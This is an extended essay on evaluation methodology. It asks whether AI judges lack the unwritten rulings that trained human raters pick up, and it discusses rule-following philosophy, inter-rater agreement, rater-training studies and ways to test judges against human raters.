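Suppose the repair chatbot starts adding links to video guides in March. The team lead decides that an answer that relies on a video cannot score above 3, because many users read it under a sink with wet hands. In May the company adds a voice mode that can play the videos, and the lead drops the limit. Each ruling fits in a sentence, but a judge prompt written in April, however carefully, will be wrong by June because it still contains the limit.

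Here the judge needs a connection to the group of raters, such as a person whose job is to update the prompt. The connection works if the judge's scores for answers with videos change when the raters' scores do, while its other scores stay the same. A prompt edit can easily change those other scores too, for instance if a new sentence about videos also lowers the judge's scores for answers with diagrams.

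### Why a longer manual cannot settle every case

A natural response to all this is to write a longer manual. Two well-known arguments suggest that nobody could ever finish it.

One argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and applies to every rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents the philosopher Saul Kripke's version. A woman who has never dealt with a number larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her this is wrong because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The suggestion is absurd, but everything she has calculated so far fits both addition and quus. If she cites a general instruction she learned at school, the sceptic can give its words a strange meaning too.

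A manual has the same problem. The company's past scores fit the padding rule its raters have in mind, but they also fit any number of bizarre rules that would score the next answer differently. The company can define padding as text the user has to read through to reach the answer, but then somebody has to decide where the answer starts. Wittgenstein states the paradox as "no course of action could be determined by a rule", in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes. He did not conclude that rules are useless and, as the philosopher Roderick Long emphasises, held that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation"; people show that they have grasped a rule by following it.

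This argument fits rater training well. At some point the Florida trainers stopped defining "ample support" and had people practise. But the argument does not show that AI judges are missing anything. It applies equally to addition, which computers do without trouble, and to human raters, who cannot get the whole standard from text either. It shows that something besides text has to determine what the manual means. An AI judge has learned to use words from an enormous number of examples, which may have given it enough of what is needed besides the text.

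Hart makes a more practical argument, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this the open texture of rules. However well rules work for ordinary cases, at some point it becomes unclear whether they apply. Guidelines for interpretation help, but they consist of general words too. Hart argues that rule-makers cannot avoid the problem because they do not know every combination of facts that will come up, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than allowing cars in the park, but had not yet considered whether it also mattered more than letting children use their toys there.

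The gas-pipe answer is a case of this kind. The company's manual limits the score of an answer that refuses "a reasonable request", and the people who wrote it had probably not considered whether a request can be both reasonable and dangerous. If so, then on Hart's view the raters settled a question the rule had left open, and it would be a mistake to ask whether their ruling uncovered the rule's true meaning or replaced it. An AI judge that had to score the answer before any such ruling would also have to settle the question, and it might reasonably choose differently.

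Even the clear cases can depend on what a rule is for. Schauer (2008) recounts how the legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out.

Both arguments concern every possible case, but a rating project only has to handle the cases it gets. Suppose raters at the repair company disagree about 10% of answers, and 300 recurring questions lie behind 95% of those disagreements. Once someone has written down a ruling on each question, only 0.5% of answers still raise an unsettled one. Hart would accept part of this reply. He grants that rules could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and people knew all their combinations. Our world is not like that, but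 he also says that plain cases recur constantly.

How much a finite list of rulings can cover depends on the subject. Hart contrasts the rule against killing, where one fact nearly always outweighs the rest, with the duty to take reasonable care, where many considerations compete and courts have to decide as cases arise. A manual for spotting instructions to build a weapon is closer to the rule against killing, and may be complete once it lists a few exceptions. A manual for judging overall helpfulness or essay quality is closer to the duty of reasonable care, so 300 sentences might not be enough, though 300 well-chosen anchor examples could do better.

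### The argument and its weak points

The case for thinking that AI judges miss something important has three premises:

1. Trained raters' verdicts depend partly on knowledge that is not in the manual.
2. A judge that receives the manual has no other access to this knowledge.
3. Where this knowledge decides a case, the judge departs from trained raters.

If all three are true, a model trained on the judge's scores learns a different standard from the one that trained raters apply.

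Premise 1 is clearly true in some cases. For example, nobody could have learned from Florida's rubric that a single mention of the camel was enough. But the amount of knowledge missing from the manual varies, and a team can reduce it by refining the manual, as the *ShiJianBench* team seems to have done. The word "knowledge" is also disputed, since Krippendorff regards unwritten understandings among raters as a defect in the method.

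Premise 2 is the most vulnerable. Language models train on scoring guides, style manuals, teachers' arguments about grades and some of the anchor papers that exam boards have published. A judge may therefore have learned conventions much like those of trained raters before anyone writes its prompt. It can also reason about what a rule is for, as Fuller's readers do when they think about the truck. The company marks down refusals because they leave the user stuck. An answer that explains how to find a gas engineer does not, and an amateur who opens a gas pipe might cause an explosion. A good reasoner could work out from this that a 2 is too low.

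Shankar and colleagues provide some support for this objection. Eight of their nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one found that the suggestions covered everything. GPT-4 was given only the prompt for the task. But most of those participants later changed their criteria while grading, so the suggestions mainly matched what they wanted at the start.

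The five language models that Szymanski and colleagues tested did worse. Their criteria were generic and stayed close to the wording of the question. For example, they included sugar content only after an answer had mentioned it, whereas a dietitian had included it from the beginning. Sometimes they contradicted the experts' criteria. One model's criteria required an algebra hint to set out the next steps, while a teacher's required it to stop after the first so that the student would do the rest. All five models date from 2024 or earlier and had minimal prompts. A stronger model that reasoned about the purpose of a hint might well agree with the teacher.

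However, better reasoning cannot recover a convention that could just as well have been different. Hart points out that it does not matter which side of the road people drive on. Nobody can deduce the side from the purpose of traffic law. Scoring has many such conventions. The purpose of the rule about refusals explains why the gas-pipe answer deserves more than a 2, but it supports a 5 about as well as a 4. It also does not determine the company's decision to reserve 2 for answers that endanger the user or leave the problem unsolved. Unless such a convention is public, it is unlikely to be in the judge's training text, which may instead contain the conventions of many other companies.

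People can mean different things by the same written rule. Two EvalGen users both had a criterion against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want Nike in the list at all, while the other wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave them the same check, which looked for the symbol and so satisfied only one of them. No judge, however well it reasoned, could have satisfied both without seeing some of their grades or asking them a question.

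So premise 2 is too strong. A capable judge probably knows or can work out many of the rulings that follow from a rule's purpose, but few of those that a group settled arbitrarily. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) suggests that judges do lack something people can supply. When judges saw human annotations for the same privacy scenario, they agreed more with each other and came closer to the researchers' gold labels. However, the comparison with gold labels covered only 60 responses, and the annotations may have given away part of the answer because they were about the same scenario.

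Premise 3 can fail even if the judge lacks the knowledge, because the judge can still give the right score for the wrong reason. This will happen fairly often on a five-point scale.

Judges also disagree with raters for reasons unrelated to unwritten knowledge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the scoring criterion for 1,000 health conversations, so a judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of pairs with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, a judge that keeps its verdict when the criterion is reversed is relying on its own preferences. It would disagree with trained raters about what the manual covers, and adding their unwritten rulings to its prompt might change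 little.

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from missing knowledge, researchers would need to give the judge the raters' manual, but they rarely can. According to *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), existing benchmarks lack the detailed guidelines of real annotation projects and give only one label per item. The paper's benchmark, ANT-A, pairs full guidelines with five independent human labels per item.

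## Whether training teaches the standard or only makes raters agree

Even if trained raters follow rules that an AI judge lacks, those rules may not be worth passing on. Raters who practise together, hear the same rulings and correct one another tend to give the same scores, whether the rules they share belong to the standard or are only habits of the group. An AI judge that ignored those habits would disagree with the raters without applying the standard any less well.

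### Krippendorff's conditions

The best-known version of this worry comes from content analysis, in which raters sort texts into categories so that researchers can draw conclusions from them. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-labelling program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. A rater is stable if she gives the same text the same label a month later. Labels are replicable if other raters, working separately from the same instructions, would assign them too. Labels are accurate if they match a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest kind, but researchers rarely have a trusted standard for their texts, so Krippendorff settles for replicability.

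To measure it, he requires raters to work independently, without discussing the task, from identical written instructions "and only these". Their qualifications should be common enough that the researcher could replace any of them. He allows training if the researcher can describe it well enough for a team elsewhere to repeat it. Florida's anchor essays, with their explanatory notes, would probably meet this condition, but a team lead's spoken answer to a question would not unless somebody wrote it down.

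Krippendorff warns that thorough but undocumented training, discussing what the instructions mean and settling doubts by consensus all produce "deceptively higher" agreement. When two strangers who share only a manual give the same scores, that is evidence that the manual conveys its meaning, but if they also attended the same meetings, their agreement may come from the meetings. Two Florida raters who both heard that one mention of the camel was enough will agree about a story that mentions the camel only in the first line, but a third person with only the rubric might score it differently.

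Many annotation projects don't meet these conditions. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that corpus annotation projects often add rules while labelling is under way, hire long-term collaborators who know what the research is for, and let raters consult each other about unforeseen problems. For *GS-BrainText* (2026), a collection of brain scan reports, five raters ranging from a medical student to a consultant neurologist met regularly to reach consensus on difficult cases. The reported agreement is high, but it cannot show how well a new team would do with the guidelines alone.

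A rise in agreement during training is also hard to interpret. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten raters labelled three batches of 50 documents. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the guidelines. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 to 0.88. The researchers think agreement rose because the raters were reaching a consensus and getting to know the guidelines, but the guidelines had also changed, and the last batch may have been easier. Testing the final guidelines on ten new raters could have helped to separate these explanations, but to save time, the researchers gave each remaining document to a single rater. The *ShiJianBench* team did test its finished manual on two new raters, who seem to have managed well with it.

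Discussion among raters does not guarantee high agreement. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes four rounds of labelling by two psychology professors and two doctoral students who study stigma. The raters had a manual with definitions, decision rules and examples. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the team refined the rules after the earlier rounds. Across all rounds, their exact agreement on whether a text expressed stigma was only 66%, and their score on AC1, another agreement statistic, was 0.40. The later rounds deliberately included harder cases, which may have lowered both figures.

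Selection can raise agreement too. For *ABCD-LINK* (2025), researchers tested 15 crowd workers on linking related passages in pairs of documents, and kept the two who best matched the researchers' own labels. After a round of feedback, those two had a kappa of about 0.6 with each other. This is a sensible way to find good raters, but the pair's agreement is weak evidence about the other 13, who had read the same guidelines.

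Researchers sometimes reward agreement within a team as a sign of good instructions. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) describes a competition in which teams wrote guidelines for labelling posts. Half of a team's guidelines score depended on how many required components the document had, and half on agreement (kappa) among the team's own raters. A team could raise its kappa by talking more, without improving its guidelines.

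### Rules picked up in training

Few researchers have looked closely at what raters learn in training. *Codeertraining* (Bernts and Hak, 1993) examines transcripts of conversations between a researcher and two raters who were classifying answers to open-ended questions. In five selections from the transcripts, Bernts and Hak found signs that the raters were also learning practical rules that did not depend on the written instructions. Training is supposed to raise agreement by explaining the theory behind the categories, but they conclude that its apparent success may be a training artifact, meaning that the training process itself produced the agreement. They call for stricter controls.

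This single qualitative study of three people makes a good case that raters can learn such rules, but it cannot show how common they are or how much agreement they account for. A rule that is missing from the instructions can also be a good one, as the repair company's rule that safety warnings are never padding would be.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described something similar in 1967. He studied people who coded the records of a psychiatric clinic and found that they relied on what they already knew about the clinic to decide how the coding rules applied. The research was supposed to find out how the clinic worked, but the coders' assumptions about that were going into the data.

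Garfinkel's finding is also a problem for Krippendorff. Lehn (2017) explains in *Ethnomethodology* that Garfinkel's followers think rules are too general to settle what to do in a particular case, so coders often need to consider things the instructions don't mention. If that is right, no team works from the written instructions "and only these", and the useful question is which additions are legitimate.

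Some additions do harm by hiding a real ambiguity. Suppose a user asks the repair chatbot, "Can I move this socket myself?" One rater thinks the user is asking how difficult the job is, another thinks the user is asking whether it is legal, and they score the answer differently. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, would call this valid disagreement, because it comes from the text, and a new pair of raters might well split the same way. They argue that forcing raters to agree in such cases risks "buying reliability at the cost of validity". A team lead who rules that such questions are always about difficulty would improve the kappa but teach raters to overlook that users might be asking about the law.

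### Rulings with authority

Krippendorff is mainly concerned with research, where readers need to know what the labels mean. An exam board or a company also wants to apply a standard that it has the right to set. Similarly, courts in common-law countries have set much of the law of negligence through their decisions. A judge who follows precedent is applying law, not just a habit picked up from colleagues, because the courts had the authority to make those decisions. Courts also publish their reasons, and higher courts can overrule their decisions.

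American medical coders, who assign standard codes to diagnoses and procedures in patient records, have a similar system. Journal of AHIMA's *Revenue Cycle* lists Coding Clinic, the American Hospital Association's published coding advice, as an official resource alongside the written guidelines. A coder or AI judge given only the guidelines would be missing part of the official standard.

Even official rulings can go beyond their authority. In RACmonitor's *Trading Rebuttals on Words versus Codes*, a contributor complains that Coding Clinic had no authority to require doctors to use words rather than a code. Another contributor had defended the requirement. Whoever is right, they could argue about the ruling because it was in print. A ruling that a team lead makes aloud during training is much harder to challenge.

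The case-law reply therefore justifies fewer rulings than it seems to. Florida's camel ruling had some authority because it came from trainers working for the state, but outsiders know about it only because auditors were present. If the people responsible for a standard would openly endorse a ruling, they can write it down, and it then also meets Krippendorff's condition and can go into a judge's prompt. It is doubtful that a judge should learn a ruling they would not endorse.

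### One policy or many opinions

Whether shared habits do harm also depends on what the developer wants from raters. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view set out in guidelines, as a social media company's moderators do. Calibration would defeat the purpose of a descriptive project, which is to record the differences between raters. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

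Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. A control group was asked to apply criteria for hate speech but was given only a short definition, and it reached 0.15. So asking raters to apply a common standard did not by itself raise agreement, but giving them detailed guidelines raised it substantially.

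This result supports Krippendorff, since the groups differed in their written instructions and the 20 people given the best instructions largely agreed. But Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with personal judgment. Rater training replaces some of those personal judgments with shared ones. For a prescriptive task, that is an improvement only if the shared judgment is the one the developer wants.

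Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets don't clearly pursue either aim. A manual is somewhat ambiguous in the same way if it sets out detailed rules and then tells raters to use their best judgment, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. A developer who replaces the raters with an AI judge has to decide whether it should copy the policy they followed or their own opinions.

### Two teams with one manual

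Suppose the repair company trains raters in Leeds and Dublin from the same manual, and the two team leads never discuss what they teach. Many of the chatbot's answers end with a short recap of the steps. The Leeds lead tells raters that the recap is padding because the user has just read the steps. The Dublin lead tells them it's useful because someone with wet hands will want a short list to glance at.

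Both teams then check the same 100 answers for padding. Thirty are padded whether or not a recap counts as padding, 30 are not padded either way, and 40 are padded only if a recap counts. Leeds finds padding in 70 answers and Dublin in 30. Within each office, two raters agree on 96 answers. Chance would produce 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% agreement, so their kappa is (0.96 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.90. Between the offices, the teams' final verdicts agree on only 60 answers. Chance would produce 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% agreement, so kappa is 0.31. Neither office would see a problem in its own figures. An AI judge that copied Leeds's final verdicts perfectly would still agree with Dublin's on only 60 answers.

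Something similar happened in medicine, where members of a trained panel agreed with each other far more than with other raters using the same tool. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, has its reviewers rate each clinical trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear, using a shared tool and handbook. For *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, 2014), a separate panel rated 109 physical therapy trials with that tool. The panel trained on ten other trials, met regularly to calibrate, and did not see Cochrane's ratings. On the overall rating, kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 within the panel and 0.02 between the panel and Cochrane's reviewers. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk, while the panel rated only 31 that way.

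The panel had followed Cochrane's guidance but added its own decision rules, such as rating selective reporting as high risk if a paper omitted more than 70% of its secondary outcomes from either the methods or the results. Such rules may explain part of the gap, but this comparison is harder to interpret than the one between Leeds and Dublin. Cochrane's ratings came from 17 separate reviews, and 12 of these did not clearly specify which outcome they had rated, so the panel and the reviewers may sometimes have rated different outcomes.

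The gap is not inevitable. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) used a revised version of the tool. On 20 trials whose ratings were reasonably varied, its reviewers gave the same overall rating as Cochrane 85% of the time (kappa = 0.70). The sample is small, but it suggests that separate teams can apply one tool in much the same way.

Discussion does not reliably bring teams closer to a common answer, either. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of reviewers talked until they agreed. Different pairs' consensus ratings matched each other less well than individual reviewers' ratings did, although the consensus comparison covered only 30 trials. If discussion mainly helped people find the right answer, the pairs should have matched each other better than the individuals did.

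The company can't use agreement within the teams to choose whether its judge should copy Leeds or Dublin, because both teams have a kappa of 0.90. It can't use replicability either, because each lead's ruling fits in a sentence and new raters could apply one as easily as the other.

The company could start by checking its own documents. The note beside one of its anchor examples defines padding as text the user has to read through to reach the answer. A recap comes after the answer, so if that note is part of the standard, Dublin is right. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2019) made a similar check and found that review authors' ratings of how trials randomised their patients often departed from Cochrane's handbook, though some authors may have had good reasons that they did not write down. The 2014 panel and Cochrane's authors had agreed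 more on this item than on any other, with a kappa of 0.62, so even separate teams that agree may not be following the manual.

Such checks would be easier if raters recorded the guideline they used for each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If Leeds raters could cite only their lead for the 40 recaps, the company would know that the rule came from the lead. A cited guideline is weaker evidence of where a label came from, because raters can choose the label first and find a guideline to justify it afterwards.

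If the documents don't settle the matter, the company could ask experts who understand what it wants from the chatbot, but trained with neither team, to score the 40 disputed answers separately and without knowing what either office decided. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how scientific papers build on each other, includes a modest check of this kind. One of its authors labelled 50 papers without seeing the raters' labels. The team calculated agreement only from independent labels, leaving out adjudicated ones, and got an alpha of 0.849. An author is hardly an outsider, but that agreement could not have come from discussing the papers.

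If the experts agreed with Dublin on 36 of the 40 answers, the Leeds rule would look like a local habit. If they split evenly, the standard is probably not definite about recaps. Experts can also agree and still be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio note of witnesses who share a prejudice. Because the manual is about helpfulness, the company could also test whether users who get a recap finish more repairs.

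If none of this favours either side, the person responsible for the manual should choose a rule and write it down for the judge to follow. If the judge copied a whole team instead, it would also pick up the team's other habits, which nobody has examined. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which models could learn well from very noisy labels when the errors had no pattern, but had trouble learning from much more consistent labels when the errors followed one. The Leeds raters mark recaps as padding nearly every time, so a model trained on their labels would probably learn to do the same, even if the Dublin raters were right.

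## Measuring what training adds and whether a judge has it

Raters can agree closely because they share a bad habit, so a better measure of training is whether it brings their scores closer to those of outside experts. Most research that measures this comes from performance appraisal, in which people rate how well an employee works. The raters often watch a video of someone at work, and researchers compare their ratings with those of experts.

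### How much training improves human ratings

Appraisal researchers have mostly studied frame-of-reference training, which tries to give every rater the same idea of good and poor performance. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) describes an early version. Raters study the job, rate a fictitious employee and justify their ratings, then discuss with the group why their ratings differ from the correct ones. Florida's essay raters did something similar with anchor papers and practice sets.

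Researchers report the effect of training as d, the gap in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much raters vary. A 1994 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found a d of 0.83. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled over four times as many studies and found 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The second estimate is probably closer to the truth because it rests on more evidence.

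Roch and colleagues found that rater training produced some of its largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across the people being rated. Scoring everyone more strictly or leniently by the same amount does not affect that correlation, so the trained raters must have got better at telling stronger performances from weaker ones.

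It also matters which part of the training improves accuracy. Hauenstein and McCusker (2017), in *Rater training*, separated the parts of frame-of-reference training and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Instruction on how to rate accurately raised agreement among raters but made them no more accurate than the control group. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace training with a longer prompt, because instruction is the easiest part to put in a prompt. But the raters were people, and a language model may learn more from an explanation than they do.

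There is far less research on exam scoring, as Raczynski (2014) notes in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*. In one of the few before-and-after studies, *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)*, Powers, Kubota and colleagues (1998) at ETS had experienced and inexperienced raters score one set of essays before standard training and another set after it. Accuracy changed most among the inexperienced raters, many of whom ended up as accurate as the experienced ones. The study counted a score as accurate if it was within one point of the official score. This is a generous standard, because a rater who gave every essay a 4 would be accurate on every essay whose official score was 3, 4 or 5.

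Everyone in the ETS study had the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at scoring or from an easier second set. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave 85 students an observation test before training, just after it and a month later. Scores rose each time, whichever kind of training the students had received. Without comparison groups, the researchers might have attributed the gains to the training.

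Training can also have no measurable effect. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The trained group's ratings tended to be more reliable and valid, but the differences were not significant and the margins of error were wide. A trial of this size that compared the average accuracy of two equal groups would miss a moderate effect (d = 0.50) about 60% of the time. But disappointing results are common in medicine, according to *Workplace-based assessment* (2012), perhaps because training there concentrates on how to use a form and ignores raters' existing ideas of good performance.

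*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy, before and after practice, of undergraduates who checked whether GPT-4 had answered tricky questions correctly. Five untrained raters tried 20 items, and their average accuracy "by majority vote" was 81%. After practice, they took a test of 100 items with gold labels and averaged 90.2%, or 92.5% without the one rater who failed.

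The gap of about ten points does not show how much training added, because the two figures measure different things. The 81% cannot be the score of a majority verdict on 20 items, which could only change in steps of five points. It probably means that 81 of the 100 individual verdicts matched the majority of the raters' own group, which would make it a measure of agreement. The items were also different, and the higher figure would be 2.3 points lower if it included the rater who failed.

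### Four sets of scores on the same items

To find out how much of the benefit of training an AI judge already has, the repair company could collect four sets of scores on the same answers. One comes from new raters who have read the manual but had no training, and another from trained raters. The judge scores the answers once with a bare prompt, which gives only the task and the scale, and once with the whole manual. Experts adjudicate every answer to set the gold labels. Suppose the results are as follows:

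| Who scored the answers | Kappa with the gold labels |
|---|---|
| New raters who have read the manual | 0.50 |
| Trained raters | 0.80 |
| Judge with a bare prompt | 0.55 |
| Judge with the manual | 0.65 |

Training is worth 0.30 to the human raters. The judge with the manual is 0.15 above the new raters, so its share of the gain is

(0.65 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.5

or half. Adding the manual to the prompt improved the judge by 0.10.

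The new raters' score is the one most often missing, and the result is hard to interpret without it. If the company knew only that the judge had a kappa of 0.65 and trained raters had 0.80, it couldn't tell how much of the gain from training the judge had. The judge's share would be 70% if new raters scored 0.30, but zero if they scored 0.65.

The fraction is only a rough guide. If the kappas for new and trained raters could each be off by 0.05, the judge's share could be anything from a third to two thirds. A share of one half also doesn't mean that the judge knows half of the unwritten conventions. It may know none of the team lead's rulings and still beat new raters because it never skips a sentence. To check, the company could look at how the judge scored the answers that most new raters got wrong and most trained raters got right.

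The adjudicators should be experts from outside both teams. If the Leeds team lead sets the gold labels, Leeds raters will look accurate when they mark a recap as padding. The company should also assign raters at random to a trained and an untrained group, because raters who score the same answers before and after training may remember them.

Davis (2014) ran the human half of this design as a before-and-after study. Twenty experienced English teachers scored recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, at first using only some scored examples as a guide. They then studied the rubric and examples with explanations, practised with feedback after every score, and did three more scoring sessions. AI judges usually start with a rubric and no examples, so for a fair comparison, untrained raters would need to start with the manual.

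### How routine items hide the gap

Most answers in everyday work are easy to score, and a judge can do well on them without knowing the unwritten conventions. Suppose the company tests its judge on 1,000 answers. The judge matches the gold label on 95% of the 900 routine answers and 55% of the 100 edge cases, such as referrals to a gas engineer. That makes 855 + 55 = 910 matches, or 91% overall.

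Suppose trained raters also match 95% of the routine labels but only 85% of the edge-case labels, for a total of 94%. The judge is 3 points behind them overall but 30 points behind on edge cases, where the company most needed to train its raters. A different judge that scored 91% on both kinds of answer would have the same total as the first but be much better at edge cases.

The company should therefore report edge cases separately. It needs to choose them before it sees the judge's scores, because a set made up of the judge's own mistakes would make any judge look bad. It could, for instance, use the questions that raters took to their team lead. It also needs many edge cases, and a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten. Even with 100 edge cases, the figure of 55% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

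A much shorter test is enough to decide whether a rater is good overall. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring Accuracy*, had 45 raters score 75 GRE responses with known scores and then another 100. Raters who did well on the first set tended to do well on the second. In 87% of cases, a test of ten responses classified raters the same way as the full 75. But ten responses would reveal very little about which rulings a rater, or a judge, had missed.

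### The alternative annotator test

Many projects have no gold labels. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a judge is an acceptable substitute for a human rater. It needs only 50 to 100 items and at least three raters from the same group as the rater being replaced.

Suppose Ann, Bill and Cath have each scored the same 100 chatbot answers. The company first sets Ann aside and compares her score for each answer with Bill's and Cath's, then compares the judge's score with theirs. It measures agreement by the share of the other two raters who chose the same label, such as "pass" or "fail", or by the distance from their scores if the scores are numerical. The judge's advantage probability is the share of answers on which it matches Bill and Cath at least as well as Ann does. Ann's advantage probability is the share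 on which she matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count for both, so the two probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose the judge gets 0.80 and Ann gets 0.85.

The company then subtracts an allowance from Ann's figure, because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If Ann is an expert, the judge has to beat 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's lead over that figure is larger than chance would explain, and here it is. If Ann were a crowd worker, the judge would have to beat 0.75, and its lead would be too small to pass the test.

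The company repeats all this for Bill and Cath, with a statistical correction because running three tests raises the chance that the judge beats a rater by luck. The judge's winning rate is the share of raters it beats. It passes with a rate of 0.5 or more, which here means beating at least two of the three. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than every rater.

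Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. With a plain prompt, no model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. Success also varied within a dataset of skin lesion photographs, where models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape.

Few-shot examples had large but inconsistent effects. On SummEval, four randomly chosen examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77. Calderon and colleagues say such gains occur because the examples show models how the raters spread their scores over the scale. On LGBTeen, in which experts assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people, the same method cut GPT-4o's winning rate from 0.55 to 0.03 but raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 0.02 to 0.61. Telling models to reason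 step by step made results worse in 45% of cases. Current models may behave differently, but developers should not assume that a prompt that helps one judge will help another.

The meaning of a pass depends on who the raters are. If Ann, Bill and Cath have only read the manual, all three might give the gas-pipe answer a 2, and a judge that also gave it a 2 would look like a good substitute. Untrained raters can also make the test too hard, since a good judge may fail if they disagree a lot with each other.

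Running the test twice, once with untrained raters and once with trained ones, would be more informative. A judge that passed with the untrained raters but failed with the trained ones would probably lack something that training had taught. The result would not be conclusive, because trained raters tend to agree with each other more, which makes each of them harder to beat.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

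When two raters disagree, a judge can't agree with both, and even highly qualified raters often disagree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, doctors decided whether a model's answer met a given criterion, with two doctors on nearly every case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts and found that doctors split on 22.5% of cases.

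If exactly two doctors rated every case, a judge could match both of them on the 77.5% of cases where they agreed, but only one of them on the other 22.5%. Its average agreement with a doctor would be at most 77.5% + 22.5% / 2, or about 89%.

The AI judge GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore argue that its score is best understood as reflecting the doctors' disagreement, not a limitation of the model. That seems too generous, because a better judge could agree with the doctors more often than they agree with each other. Two doctors agree on 77.5% of cases, well short of 89%, and a judge that only equals them is about as good as one more doctor.

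Most of the variation in the doctors' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between doctors for only 2.4%, so the doctors did not disagree mainly because some were stricter than others. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information made a clearer difference. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When nothing was missing but the medical question itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. The people who write test items could therefore prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing facts, but not most of them, because this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

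It is unclear how much calibration sessions could reduce the remaining disagreement. If two doctors hold different views about when a chatbot should recommend a hospital visit, a ruling could settle how to score those cases. But if a doctor would give a different verdict on another day, there may be no view to correct. No doctor in HealthBench rated the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Inconsistency could account for a large part. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

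Another panel might also have ruled differently on the adjudicated gold labels. To check, the repair company could have a second panel adjudicate the 100 edge cases without seeing the first panel's rulings. If the panels agreed on 90, the judge's 55% would be a serious failure. If they agreed on only 60, the company should question its gold labels before blaming the judge.

### What the existing studies leave out

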